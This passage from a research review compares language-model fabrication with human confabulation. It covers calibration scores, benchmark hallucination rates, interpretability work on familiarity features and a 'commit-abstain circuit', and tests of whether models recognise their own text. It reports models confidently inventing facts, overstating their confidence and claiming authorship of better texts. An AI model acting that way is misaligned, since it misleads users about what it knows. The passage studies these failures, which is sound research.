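Lower is better for both measures. The model would have got the same Brier score, 0.25, by assigning 50% every time, so its confident answers did not improve its score overall. The three confident mistakes added 2.43 to the total of 5, far more than the seven confident successes did.

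A low ECE can be misleading. The model got 11 of the 20 answers right, so if it had said "55%" every time, its ECE would have been zero. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, such a model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. A user would learn how often it errs but not which answers to check. The original model was worse calibrated but gave some indication of which answers were wrong, since its AUROC of about 0.65 means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance.

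Researchers who test human source memory distinguish sensitivity from criterion, and a similar distinction applies to a model's answers. Sensitivity is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is the confidence level below which the model says "I don't know", and a developer can move it without making the model any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

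Good calibration does not prevent fabrication. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. For example, a model might give a date a 1% chance of being correct when asked for its confidence, yet state the same date without warning when the question doesn't mention confidence.

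### What stated confidence is worth

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced two measures that later studies use as comparisons. P(True) is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when shown a proposed answer along with other answers it has generated. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The results showed that models could sometimes evaluate their own answers.

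In Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 tests, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, against 0.790 for semantic entropy. They concluded that models are better at knowing what they don't know than the 2022 work had suggested, but that ["they just don't know they know what they don't know"]. This gives the model too much credit, because a researcher finds the variation by comparing ten answers, and a model writing one answer doesn't have the other nine. Varied results also don't require any monitoring, since rolling a die produces them. P(True) scores did seem to improve in larger models, so newer ones may have narrowed the difference.

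Stated confidence is still unreliable in more recent tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and gave them Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than calibrated random guessing. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models are often systematically overconfident, and that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, can make this worse.

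In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case from research mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, then state a probability for each. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, compared with about 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10%.

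Resolving a tenth of a set of open research problems is a considerable achievement, and the test may exaggerate how overconfident the model is in general. The test used only problems for which the model's own estimates were high, and this selection favours estimates that are too high by chance. Predicting whether one can prove something also differs from judging whether one has remembered a fact. Still, the gap of more than 50 points is too large to attribute to selection alone.

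Kim and colleagues asked several families of models factual questions and had them give a confidence score between 0% and 100% with each answer. The models consistently gave high scores to wrong answers, and scores near zero when they said they didn't know. The scores therefore mostly showed whether a model claimed to know the answer, which was already clear from its wording, and gave little warning of fabrications.

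Models may be overconfident partly because their confidence estimates don't depend on the answers they have given, according to work cited in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. If so, a model might be equally sure of a birthday whether it had written 3 July or 15 June.

### How often current models fabricate

A model can have several fabrication rates, because researchers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. The following figures are for two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions.

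| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 15 | 28 |
| Declined to answer | 5 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 28% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 16% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 75% | 40% |

Model A makes about half as many errors but looks much worse on the last line, because it rarely answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. That line is useful for studying honesty, while users can judge from the line above it how far to trust an answer they have received.

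*Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reports that the model ranked first for factual recall among the models tested on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. It ranked only 15th on the benchmark's "non-hallucination rate", which is based on how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing or admitting ignorance. Fable 5 also ranked first on the overall index, which balances recall against invention.

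Developers publish the results of their own tests of new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe uneven progress. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June, describes the model's hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. In July Anthropic reported a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If that finding is correct, other evidence revealed uncertainty that the model's fluent answers did not show.

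The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is the most informative about abstention. Anthropic found that on factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. This is what one would expect if Mythos 5.1 knew no less than Mythos 5 and could tell good answers from bad ones about as well, but needed less confidence before answering and so fabricated more.

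Outsiders can find such results hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's highest score at any level of effort for each evaluation. Users can learn little from that maximum about how often the model will fabricate at the setting they use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, also told the magazine that the model's system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations.

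Marking the answers adds further uncertainty. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, note that automated judges often check whether a short reference answer supports everything the model wrote. If the reference answer to a question about fado music is "Portugal", a model that correctly adds that fado comes from Lisbon may be marked as hallucinating. For most combinations of judge and model, the judge's agreement with people improved when it was told to look for false claims instead.

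Human markers found false claims in 38.0% of answers from Gemma-2-9B, 44.7% from Llama-3-8B and 51.0% from Mistral-7B. These are small, older models, and the researchers don't offer the figures as general rates. The rate varied more by question set than by model. It was 30.3% for a set of trivia questions and 72.3% for questions that required combining several facts.

### "I don't know" in patients and models

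Confabulating patients and language models can both be confidently wrong, but they show confidence differently. A patient may act on a false belief, for example by leaving the ward to go to work. With a model, the evidence is either the confidence rating it gives when asked or a lack of hedging, and models write most things without hedging.

The evidence so far suggests that patients and models also differ in when they admit ignorance. Dalla Barba's patients usually said "I don't know" when asked about distant dates but not when asked about yesterday. In the studies of models, changing the instructions or reasoning mode greatly changed the number of such replies to the same questions. A model's "I don't know" therefore looks more like a style of answering than a report that nothing came to mind.

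Instructions affect patients too, so the difference is not absolute. New instructions alone stopped one of Schnider's patients from denying every repetition in the picture test. Models may also decline more often when they lack the answer, in which case the instruction would only shift their threshold for declining. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to check which questions models answer with "I don't know", as well as how many.

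*Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025) proposes a shared task for directly comparing people and models. Ambiguous or misleading cues prompt people to retrieve long-term memories and check them, and models get parallel prompts. Šardi and Repovš expect models to confabulate more when the prompts are vaguer, but have so far published only the plan.

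Researchers could also measure semantic entropy in patients by asking the same question on ten different days. Healthy people would tend to remember and repeat their earlier answers, but patients with severe amnesia would often start afresh, much as a model does in a new conversation. A patient's fixed belief about being at work should then give low entropy, and answers made up on the spot should give high entropy. A model's invented birthday would resemble only the made-up answers.

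## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer?

Repeated questioning shows how much a model's answers vary, while studies of its activations can show what it computes before answering. These studies have found that many models register whether a name is familiar before they produce the first word of an answer. This finding has led to a familiarity account of fabrication, which holds that a chatbot tends to decline factual questions by default, but a familiar name switches that tendency off. On this account, the chatbot fabricates when the name is familiar but it lacks the requested fact.

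### Known and unknown names

The idea comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates the activations h as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at any one token:

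h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength at that token, and b is a constant. Researchers call the directions features and work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also steer the model by adding more of one feature.

For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. One feature was active on known names of all four types, including LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also activated this second feature.

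Steering showed that these features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature during 100 questions about unknown names, the smaller chat model declined almost every time. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Adding the known-name feature had a weaker effect, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Both features were already present in Gemma before post-training, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal.

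The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma, certain attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when it was well known. Steering may therefore have caused some of the refusals by limiting the model's access to the facts, as well as by signalling that they were missing.

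### Declining by default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and proposed how it works. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers.

The model answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan but declined to name a sport for a person named Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes used words that suggested uncertainty.

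The researchers also studied a fabrication that occurred without intervention. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The model declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. His name seems to have been familiar enough to prevent a refusal, although the model could not supply a paper he had written.

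This is one example from a single model, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the account is incomplete. The default is also specific to the trained assistant. Given an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport outside a conversation, the same model supplied "pickleball".

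### Directions linked to invented facts

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, looked for a direction in activations linked to inventing facts about unknown things. They asked Llama 3 8B questions about real and made-up names in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and law. When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist, the model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness.

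When the researchers steered the model one way along the direction, it replied that there was no such disorder, and when they steered it the other way, it invented a different set of symptoms. Steering along a direction found with celebrity questions also reduced fabrication in the other categories, and moderate steering had little effect on the facts the model gave about real names. The signal was clearest just before the first word of the answer, which suggests the model is largely reacting to the question.

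A classifier trained on celebrity questions distinguished real names from made-up ones in the other categories with 91.5% to 99% accuracy. One trained on medical questions did little better than chance in the other categories. The two groups of questions differed in whether the name was real, so the direction may represent an unfamiliar name rather than the act of inventing something. Ardoin and colleagues partly address this by showing that classifiers trained on questions that need no facts, such as asking for the last letter of "Marie Curie", did not work on the factual questions. The direction therefore seems to depend on the model needing to know something about the name.

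Familiarity can't be the only influence, because models respond differently to equally unfamiliar names depending on the question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models for 15 kinds of fact about made-up subjects. For each kind, they also measured how well a single linear formula could convert a model's activations for a real subject, such as a landmark, into those for the right answer, such as its country. The better the formula worked for a kind of fact, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

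Lu and colleagues suggest that a formula of this kind gives a model an easy way to produce a plausible answer without the particular fact. Countries fit such a formula well, and one model placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The names of chief executives fit less well. Some kinds of fact also have a few very common answers, which makes guessing easier, and Lu and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

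*Ghost Tracks* offers a different, still preliminary explanation. It links fabrications to several competing interpretations that stay active through the model's layers, while correct answers tended to have one dominant feature. This would fit an invented birthday, where many dates compete, better than the Karpathy answer.

Steering experiments can also mislead. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, steering a single feature did not improve a model's choice of when to decline to answer. Removing 200 features at once had a clear effect, but mainly because it damaged the model's answers. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. An intervention can change how often a model declines without acting on the mechanism that normally determines when it does.

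### Signals that don't change the answer

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found familiarity signals in models that never declined to answer. Brzezinka asked models to identify Polish people and cities, some of them invented. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe on the activations at the end of the question distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so the probe probably relied on more than spelling.

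Only one of the four models, Gemma-4-12B, ever declined to answer. The other three never declined in 1,600 answers each, a quarter of which were about invented names, even though their activations contained information that could have prevented many fabrications.

Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction while it answered questions about athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Steering with the same strength in random directions produced garbled text rather than refusals. The test used 42 names in each group, and steering continued throughout the answer, so it does not show that this direction normally controls whether the model refuses.

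Even in this model, whether it declined to answer depended on more than familiarity. The model declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. A familiar name also did not guarantee a correct answer. The model was willing to answer questions about 149 real names, but it was usually right about only 13 of them.

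A probe may detect clues in the question rather than anything about the model's knowledge. For example, a question that mentions a recent year probably concerns something that happened after the training data ends. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question and labels such as its subject area. Both were used to predict whether a model would decline or give a wrong answer. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the difference on the same questions was too small to be reliable.

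The results were different when Kazei tried to predict whether an answer would be right. Activations added at most about three points for Qwen3-1.7B, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions, and the probe kept most of its advantage when Kazei trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Whether a retained fact and an invented one look different inside a model seems to depend on the model. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions it tended to get confidently wrong, which may have strengthened the signal.

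Kazei's questions included obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B named the wrong actor. It got two-thirds of these obscure questions wrong but never declined one. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, so it apparently declined because of signs that a question was too recent, not simply because it lacked the answer.

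The gap also appears when researchers ask a model directly what it knows. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew particular names, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Yet among the questions it answered, one feature's activity distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. A forum post, *Abstention geometry*, similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline to answer.

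### The commit-abstain circuit

None of this explains why a model whose activations mark a question as unanswerable still answers it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, and half the questions in each set were unanswerable. In the first set, the unanswerable questions have no known answer. In the second, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and in the third, they are missing one of the documents needed to work out the answer.

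A model calculates the probabilities of the next token from raw scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues identified 17 tokens with which models typically start to decline, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I", and counted all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

Δ(x) = highest answering logit − highest abstaining logit

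A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. One model had a margin of 3.25 for an unanswerable question. Because probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, its top answering token was about 26 times as likely as its top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how often an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one. Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 5, 3 and 1, and three unanswerable ones have margins of 4, −1 and −2. The answerable question has the higher margin in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The model would still answer the unanswerable question whose margin is 4, because that margin is above zero.

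The mean AUROC was 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and question sets. The models still answered an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and describe it as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

Their own figures only partly support that description, because the models also declined about 29% of the answerable questions. On the measures used for human source judgements, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.15 and a criterion (c) of about 0.03, so on average the models hardly favoured answering over declining. Individual models differed. Ministral 3 14B answered 36% of the unanswerable questions and declined 9% of the answerable ones, while Qwen 3.5 9B answered 11% and declined 45%.

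### How the researchers found the components

A language model consists of layers, each with several attention heads and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. Every one of these components adds its output to the running activations. Researchers can therefore write the margin, to a good approximation, as a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here v₁ is the contribution of the first component, K is the number of components, and κ is the remainder. A positive contribution makes the model more likely to answer.

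To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues selected about 80 candidates per model and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Components whose gates followed the pressure were irrelevant.

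The researchers repeated this from ten random starting points and kept only the components that had the same role in at least eight runs. They call this set the commit-abstain circuit, and it contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually answered. It then fell sharply when the model declined, but kept rising for a while when the model answered. Components that promoted committing to an answer also tended to come earlier, outnumbering the others by about 2.5 to 1 on average in the first 70% of the layers, though by only 1.2 to 1 in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up early in the model, and that later components correct it too weakly.

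### How strong is the evidence for weak correction?

Amplifying the abstention-promoting components to as much as three times their normal strength reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The amplification made the models less likely to answer in general, much as a stricter criterion for answering would.

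Removing the abstention-promoting components changed more decisions from declining to answering (17.1%) than from answering to declining (7.8%), as expected. Unexpectedly, removing the commitment-promoting components had a stronger effect in the same direction, changing 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to declining. Models should have declined more if those components simply pushed them to answer. The components seem instead to carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, because removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average.

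The confusion comes partly from the labels. The gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions to answerable and unanswerable questions, not to the direction it pushes. In an example from the paper, a component that pushes towards answering every question counts as abstention-promoting because it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones.

Another difficulty is that the effects of these interventions were measured on the margin, not on complete answers. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B until nearly all its fabrications began like refusals, usually with "As", but only about a third of the replies were refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, worked equally well. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into fabrications but left correct answers intact. Kazei's steering controlled how a reply began, not what the model knew.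 The margin may therefore not match behaviour as closely after components are amplified or removed as it did in the unmodified models.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to decline, using the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than using the margin alone. The improvement shows that the components contain information that is lost when the model adds up their contributions. Most of the improvement came from needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures imply that the classifier would still answer about 25% of the unanswerable ones, compared with about 30% before.

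Many of those answers may not be fabrications like the invented birthdays. In one of the paper's two detailed examples, Llama 3.2 3B agreed that data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The question set lists this as an unsolved research problem. In the other, Ministral 3 3B was given a passage stating that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and was asked whose key figures had returned. It replied that Labour's had not. The reply counted as a failure to decline, although it was true and arguably corrected the question.

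### The comparison with people

The Karpathy answer resembles the experiment in which distracted students mistook names they had recently read for famous ones. In both cases, familiarity with a name took the place of more specific knowledge. But the students made a source error, because they were wrong about why the name was familiar. Karpathy's name was familiar to the model because he is a well-known researcher, and the model erred because this familiarity suppressed the refusal even though it could not name one of his papers.

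The feeling of rightness is a closer match, because it too would be a fast signal that lets a false answer through, whatever the answer's origin. But a feeling of rightness is about a memory that has already come to mind, whereas most of these studies measured activations before the model had written anything. The signals they found may therefore be mainly about the question rather than the particular answer that follows.

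The late correction that Nguyen and colleagues describe also differs from the slow, deliberate check in human memory. It happens in the later layers of the network, all of which run before the first word appears. A model that writes an answer, examines it and takes it back would be a better equivalent of a person remembering that Frank was out of town.

None of these signals indicates where an answer came from. The commit-abstain margin reflects whether a question seems answerable, and the familiarity features reflect whether a name is known. A source monitor would need to register that the title of the ImageNet paper came from training but its connection to Karpathy did not. Whether models keep any internal trace of an answer's source is a separate question. The evidence so far points more directly to a failure to monitor whether an answer is available than to a failure to monitor its source.

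"Failure" may be too strong a word for the models that never decline. Confabulating patients have lost a check that used to work, but these models may never have learned to decline when a name is unfamiliar. Their behaviour would also fit bluffing. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure in which people answer questions they don't know the answers to. Asked about GROUP BY, a command that summarises rows in a database, one person described a way of running queries in parallel. The explanation was wrong but had the same structure as a correct one. People can produce such text while knowing that they are guessing.

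Brzezinka has not yet tested whether steering could make the three families that never decline to answer start declining. If a modest push towards "unfamiliar" were enough, the signal would already be able to influence their answers, and they would just be answering on too little evidence. If even a strong push only garbled the text, the signal would have no effect on the decision to answer, which would look more like a failure of monitoring.

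## Can a model tell its own words from words it was given?

The activation studies mostly measured whether a model had an answer, not where the answer came from. An easier question about source is whether the model or the user produced a given word in their conversation. In people, telling one's own words from someone else's is a form of reality monitoring. A model that can't make this distinction might treat its own mistake as something the user told it.

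### A word-pair test for models

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a word-pair task from research on people. For half of the pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For the other half, it received only the first word and had to fill in a blank with a word of its own, such as "needle" after "thread". It then had to label the second word "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

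The researchers tested six models that anyone can download: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In the first experiment, they asked the question about source immediately. Some trials put the whole task into one exchange, and others spread it over four turns. Each model judged 144 supplied words and 144 of its own in each format.

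All six models identified their own words every time, although this was easier because the blank and the word that filled it were still in the same short conversation. Accuracy on supplied words varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4% right in the single exchange and 100% over four turns, but the smaller Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right over four turns, misidentifying more than half of the supplied words as its own.

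### Reading hallucinations

Many of the errors began before the model was asked about source. A model that received "thread" and "sharp" might write "needle" instead of copying "sharp". Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. The output alone can't show whether the model misread its context, which would be close to misperception, or produced a likely associate despite the instruction to copy.

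A reading hallucination also makes the source question hard to score. The model came up with "needle" itself, but the scoring counts "internal" as wrong because the task supplied a different word. In the single exchange, Gemma 3 12B failed to copy 63.2% of the supplied words, but it correctly identified the source of all 53 that it copied. Most of its apparent source errors were therefore copying errors.

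Spreading the task over four turns reduced its copying errors to 10.4%, but its source judgements got worse. Of the 129 words it copied correctly, it identified only 53.5% as supplied. The misses are better evidence of a source error, since the model copied the word correctly and then labelled it as its own.

### Testing after a delay

In the second experiment, each model completed 10 or 20 pairs before it was asked about any sources. It then received only the first word of each pair again and had to say where the second word had come from. The researchers ran this 200 times for each model in each condition, which gave 72,000 source judgements.

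Accuracy fell to 47.6% for the models' own words and 66.4% for supplied words, where guessing would give 50%. Copying errors no longer explained the problem, because without feedback the models still misjudged about a fifth of the supplied words they had copied correctly.

In half of the runs, each new item came with feedback on the previous one. During the source test, this feedback gave the previous item's correct source. The table shows average accuracy with and without feedback. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from these averages as before. A negative criterion means a preference for answering "supplied".

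| | Supplied words | Own words | Both | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Without feedback, the models did better on supplied words largely because they tended to answer "supplied". Feedback removed this bias but did not improve overall accuracy, because judgements of the models' own words got better while judgements of supplied words got worse by about as much. The averages therefore don't support Ranjan and colleagues' suggestion, based on the improvement for the models' own words, that feedback did more than make the models less likely to answer "supplied".

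The averages hide large differences between models. Llama 3.3 70B had a sensitivity of 2.01 in the shorter test without feedback, while most others were near zero. In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B labeled all of its own words as supplied.

Feedback lowered Gemma 3 12B's sensitivity to −0.95 in the shorter test. A negative value means the model tended to give the wrong answer, so reversing its answers would have made it fairly accurate. The model may sometimes have repeated the source named in the latest feedback. With five words of each kind in random order, the next word has the same source as the last in only four cases out of nine. But that strategy would give a sensitivity of only about −0.3, so it can't fully explain the result.

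Feedback also multiplied the odds of a reading hallucination by 3.7, even though the messages told the models when they had failed to copy a word. The cause could be the content of the messages or the length they added to the conversations, since longer lists also led to more copying errors.

### When accuracy and confidence come apart

In the shorter test, feedback raised the sensitivity of Llama 3.3 70B from 2.01 to 2.28. The model did well, since the scoring method allows a maximum of about 2.77 with five words of each kind. But with feedback, its confidence became misleading, as it tended to be higher when the model was wrong. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect judgements by confidence was 0.34, where 0.5 is chance.

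This figure mixes supplied words with the model's own, which can distort it. Suppose a model judges four supplied words correctly with a confidence of 6 and a fifth incorrectly with a confidence of 5. It then judges all five of its own words correctly with a confidence of 4. Among the supplied words, the error has the lowest rating. Across all ten words, only four of the nine correct judgements have a higher rating than the error, which gives a score of 0.44.

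Something similar seems to have happened with Llama 3.3 70B. For supplied words alone, feedback brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. But its ratings for the two kinds of word were not comparable, so they would still mislead a user who relied on them to decide which judgements to check.

Across all six models, confidence after the delay was almost unrelated to accuracy. On the six-point scale, the models rated their confidence in correct judgements 0.06 points higher than in incorrect ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. Differences between models were far larger.

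### Comparison with human source memory

People who did a similar task with material from the same word lists tended to mistake imagined words for supplied ones. They were as confident in their wrong judgements about imagined words as in their right ones. After a delay without feedback, the models also tended to mistake their own words for supplied ones. They attributed 61.5% of their own words to the task, but claimed only 23.7% of the supplied words as their own. Human accuracy in such studies is usually well above chance, so most of the models did worse than people after the delay, though the studies differ too much for a precise comparison.

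But the models' bias depended on the format. In the immediate test, several had tended to claim supplied words as their own. Henkel and Franklin found that people make more source errors when an object they imagined is related to objects they saw. The models instead made slightly fewer copying errors in the first experiment, and slightly better source judgements in the second, when the words in a pair were more closely related.

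The most important difference is that the models were supposed to still have the whole conversation in their context during the delayed test, including every blank they had filled. They could have answered each question by finding the first word and checking whether a blank had followed it. According to the source monitoring framework, people have to infer a source because their memories usually carry no label, but here the text showed the source. The models' errors are more like those of someone who misreports who spoke at a meeting despite having the minutes.

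Ranjan and colleagues connect the advantage for supplied words to Johnson and Raye's idea that memories of perceived events have more perceptual detail. This explanation is hard to apply to a transcript, where supplied words and the model's own words are both plain text. A supplied word might be easier to find because it appears twice, in the user's message and in the model's copy. The tendency to answer "supplied" already explains much of the advantage.

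The models also may not always have had the full transcript. The researchers left the maximum context length at the default of Ollama, the software that ran the models. If a long conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs could have dropped out, and the model could not have consulted them. The conversations with feedback were most at risk because they were the longest. Missing text is unlikely to explain all the failures, since Llama 3.3 70B did well even on the longer lists without feedback.

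### Claiming the better text

Longer texts contain more clues to who wrote them, such as style, but models are still unreliable when asked directly who wrote one. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on text that any of them might have written. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time, and most models did worse. When asked to name the model that had written a text, the models did little better than chance.

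Other studies have found better recognition. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. The models usually did better comparing their own text with another model's than judging one text alone. They also did better when the texts appeared in a user's message than when the same texts appeared as the model's own earlier replies. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models relied on the markers that show whose turn it is.

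Models often claimed to have written whichever text they considered better. When they compared pairs, how often they preferred their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they correctly identified it, depending on the type of text. Accuracy was high when the other text came from a weaker model and fell below chance when it came from a stronger one, whose work the models tended to claim.

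Quality doesn't fully explain how models recognize their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that most models would still do somewhat better than chance against equally capable rivals. But training can make a model label text in another model's style as its own. After the researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by one of the Qwen models as its own, it also ranked the Qwen model's text higher when judging quality.

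Hollins and colleagues found a different pattern in people, who credited their own ideas to a partner nearly as often as they claimed the partner's ideas as their own. A model that claims the best text may be using quality as a clue to authorship rather than showing a self-serving bias. That clue is reasonable if the model usually writes better than the models it is compared with, and it misleads only when the other author is better.

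### Lower uncertainty about its own text

A model may also react differently to its own text without being asked who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for this difference in the entropy of the model's predictions. This entropy has the same formula as semantic entropy, but the sum is over possible next tokens instead of groups of answers.

Asvin G. and Lindsey collected answers to the same 20 questions from five post-trained models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and had every model read all the answers. Each model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this held for all five, it can't be explained just by one model writing unusually predictable text. Overall, they report that entropy is three to four times lower when models continue their own text.

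The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, but that comparison is imperfect because it was reading answers that the post-trained version had written. A test of OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, avoided this problem by having each version read its own text. The pretrained version still showed no advantage for text it had written.

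The advantage appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After the next stage, which uses preferences between pairs of answers, it also appeared for text in the user's turn and text without markers. Neither stage requires the model to learn from its own output, so a model can apparently learn to react to its own text without training on it.

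The advantage also varied with model size, from close to zero at about two billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

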